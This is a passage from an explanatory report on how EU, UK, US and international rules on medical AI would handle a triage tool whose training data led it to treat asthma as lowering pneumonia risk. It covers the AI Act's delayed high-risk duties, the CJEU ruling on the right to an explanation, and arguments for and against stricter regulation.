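The regulation also defines clinical benefit fairly broadly. It includes better outcomes for patients and positive effects on how hospitals manage patients or on public health. The maker could therefore present fewer intensive care admissions as a benefit, but would still have to show that this benefit outweighed the risks. It can't do that properly without knowing how patients fare on an ordinary ward.

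### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These generally include medical software that an independent body has to assess before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk* notes that only a narrow category of devices, such as some in class I, may fall outside this group because their makers can certify them without an independent body.

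Several articles of the Act bear on explanation:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output.
- Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore or override it. The stated reason is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
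- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. A black box with a list of important variables could satisfy Articles 13 and 14 if users could interpret its output well enough.

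Article 86 applies to a list of sensitive uses in the Act's third annex, so it doesn't cover every medical device. The list includes systems for the triage of emergency patients. A tool that helps an emergency department decide who goes to intensive care would probably qualify, but one that doctors use for patients already on a ward might not.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, patients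 may be unable to rely on it until the postponed duties apply.

Lawmakers considered removing medical devices from this part of the Act. The European Parliament had proposed applying the AI requirements through device law instead, and trade associations supported a single system. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the final agreement kept both sets of rules for medical devices but exempted industrial AI.

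DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department that would take AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules, though the Commission could later bring them back in. The proposal was still under negotiation when DQS described it.

### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

EU data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the assessment worked.

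In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU held that a customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment. The explanation had to show which of the customer's personal data the assessment had used, and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. People need this explanation so that they can "understand and challenge the automated decision", in the words of the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

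A company can't refuse to explain how its credit scoring works simply because the method is a trade secret. It has to give the information to an authority or court, which balances the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor normally makes the decision about intensive care. However, the court had already interpreted that phrase broadly in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* reports that a credit score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. A patient could argue that the same applies when doctors nearly always follow a triage score. The judgments were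 about contracts, so a court might not agree.

If the patient won, the hospital might have to explain that the tool would have recommended intensive care had the patient not had asthma. This could expose the error, because the patient might well object to the idea that asthma made their pneumonia less dangerous, which a doctor who sees hundreds of predictions may overlook. But a patient with severe pneumonia is unlikely to request an explanation before the decision takes effect, so the right to one is more likely to help the patient's family find the error afterwards and protect later patients.

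### The United Kingdom and international principles

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in the United Kingdom, mainly under regulations from 2002. These require devices to be safe and perform as intended, but do not require models to be interpretable. The MHRA acknowledged a gap in 2022, when its plans for software and AI included "Project Glass Box", which was to examine how a model's interpretability affects its safety and effectiveness.

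Much of the relevant guidance is international. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. An international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The principles cover representative data, separate training and test sets, clear information for users, and monitoring after release. They also recommend that companies test how well people perform with the model's help, not just how well the model performs alone.

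The three agencies added principles on transparency in 2024. Under these principles, companies should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", which allows for black-box models. Neither set of principles is legally binding.

The principle most relevant to the asthma error is that a model's design should suit the available data and reflect the device's intended use. A careful company would see that records of patients who received intensive care are poor evidence of how those patients would do without it. But the principles don't mention treatment, and a company could easily take this one to mean only that the patients in its data should resemble the hospital's patients.

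### What each rule requires

| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation of a single output | Data and performance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act test, as the FDA interprets it | No | Partly, to avoid device rules | Yes, to avoid device rules | Professionals should use their own judgement |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | No | Not in every case | Yes | Safety and effectiveness |
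| ONC model card (ends 28 December 2026) | No | No | Yes | Users should know what a tool is for and its risks |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | No | Yes | Benefits should outweigh risks |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from August 2028 for devices) | No | Partly, where applicable | Yes | Users should be able to interpret and override the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for some decisions | No | People should be able to exercise their rights |
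| EU data protection law, after C-203/22 | No | Yes, for automated decisions | No | People should be able to challenge the decision |
| International machine learning principles | No | Only as part of clear information for users | Yes | Safe and effective devices |

### Whether the triage tool would pass

The maker of the triage tool could honestly meet most of the data and performance requirements without revealing the error, because the tool's predictions match the recorded deaths, even among patients with asthma. The maker could also correctly state that the test patients came from the same kind of hospital as the intended patients.

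An explanation would give the doctor a better chance of catching the error, because it would show that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model made clinicians do worse even when they saw heat maps, and they were not treating an emergency. The FDA is probably right to doubt that a doctor can review the basis for an urgent recommendation. It would therefore regulate the tool as a device, which helps only if the reviewers ask what would happen to patients without intensive care.

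The AI Act has a more promising requirement in Article 10, under which developers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. The triage tool's developer would correctly state that the data measure deaths among patients who received intensive care, while the tool's recommendations depend on the assumption that they measure how dangerous the disease is. Anyone who wrote down both parts would see the problem. But a developer could also satisfy the article on paper by writing that the label represents death within 30 days, which is true but doesn't reveal the problem.

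Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This could apply to a model that learns from the deaths of patients it helped to exclude from intensive care. It would not apply to the original asthma error, because that error came from decisions doctors made before the tool existed.

Regulators could instead ask for a simple count of how many patients in the training data received the treatment that the tool would deny them. All of the patients with asthma did. The main rules and principles do not explicitly call for this count.

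### The argument that the rules are too weak

Critics can point out that the rules rely heavily on doctors to notice faults. The clearest case is the Cures Act test, which exempts software from FDA review if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations, even though no regulator has checked whether professionals find errors by doing so. The FDA notes that companies may sometimes need to test this with users, but it doesn't always expect them to.

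The protection has also weakened in the past year. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls ONC's model cards, though narrow, some of the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. ONC has now removed them, and the EU has delayed its high-risk duties for medical devices by a year. The FDA changed its decision support guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of that size.

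Hospitals may have to do more of the checking. Legal 500 reports that commenters on ONC's proposal warned that healthcare providers would need to verify software capabilities themselves and negotiate to keep them. A large university hospital might manage this for a predictive tool because it has statisticians who can request the training data and know what to look for, but a small rural hospital probably has no such staff.

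This argument is strong for treatment confounding, but restoring the old rules wouldn't be enough. The model card described how a company built and tested its tool, and the asthma model would have done well on such tests.

### The argument that the rules burden useful tools

Delays in regulatory review can also lead to deaths. In the randomised trial by Arabi and colleagues, a sepsis alert reduced the risk of death in hospital, and the FDA now regulates alerts of this kind as devices. If review keeps a working alert out of hospitals for a year, some patients will die whom it would have saved. Those deaths are hard to count because nobody can tell which patients they were.

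Some lawyers think the FDA has gone further than Congress intended. Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, argued in 2022 that the limit on time-critical software does not appear in the law and, in the words of BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson Rips FDA Guidance for CDS Software*, "effectively handcuffs" developers and doctors. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* reports wider criticism that the 2022 guidance could inhibit innovation.

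The FDA has a better answer now that it has moved the limit to the fourth condition, which requires software to enable an independent review. A review isn't much use if the doctor has no time to do it. But the law refers to the software's purpose, so a company could still argue that it only has to supply the information and let the doctor decide how long to spend on it.

European companies object mainly to duplication. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted them to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Baker McKenzie accepts that the AI Act covers training data and bias more explicitly, but argues that the existing device rules could handle many of these concerns with specific guidance. A second set of documents might not make the triage tool safer, because a company could repeat the same accuracy results in both sets.

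ONC makes a similar case about model cards. The US health department estimates that the whole deregulatory rule will save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record companies, welcomed several of the changes. Hospitals may not save much, since ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in innovation instead of lowering prices. The estimate also covers many requirements unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

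Critics can fairly say there is no proof that model cards helped patients, but the cards may still have been useful. They could have helped a hospital reject an unsuitable tool before any patient depended on it, a benefit that a study of patients' outcomes would easily miss. A shorter card with less general description might have satisfied both critics and supporters if it had also required companies to report how they had treated the patients in their data.
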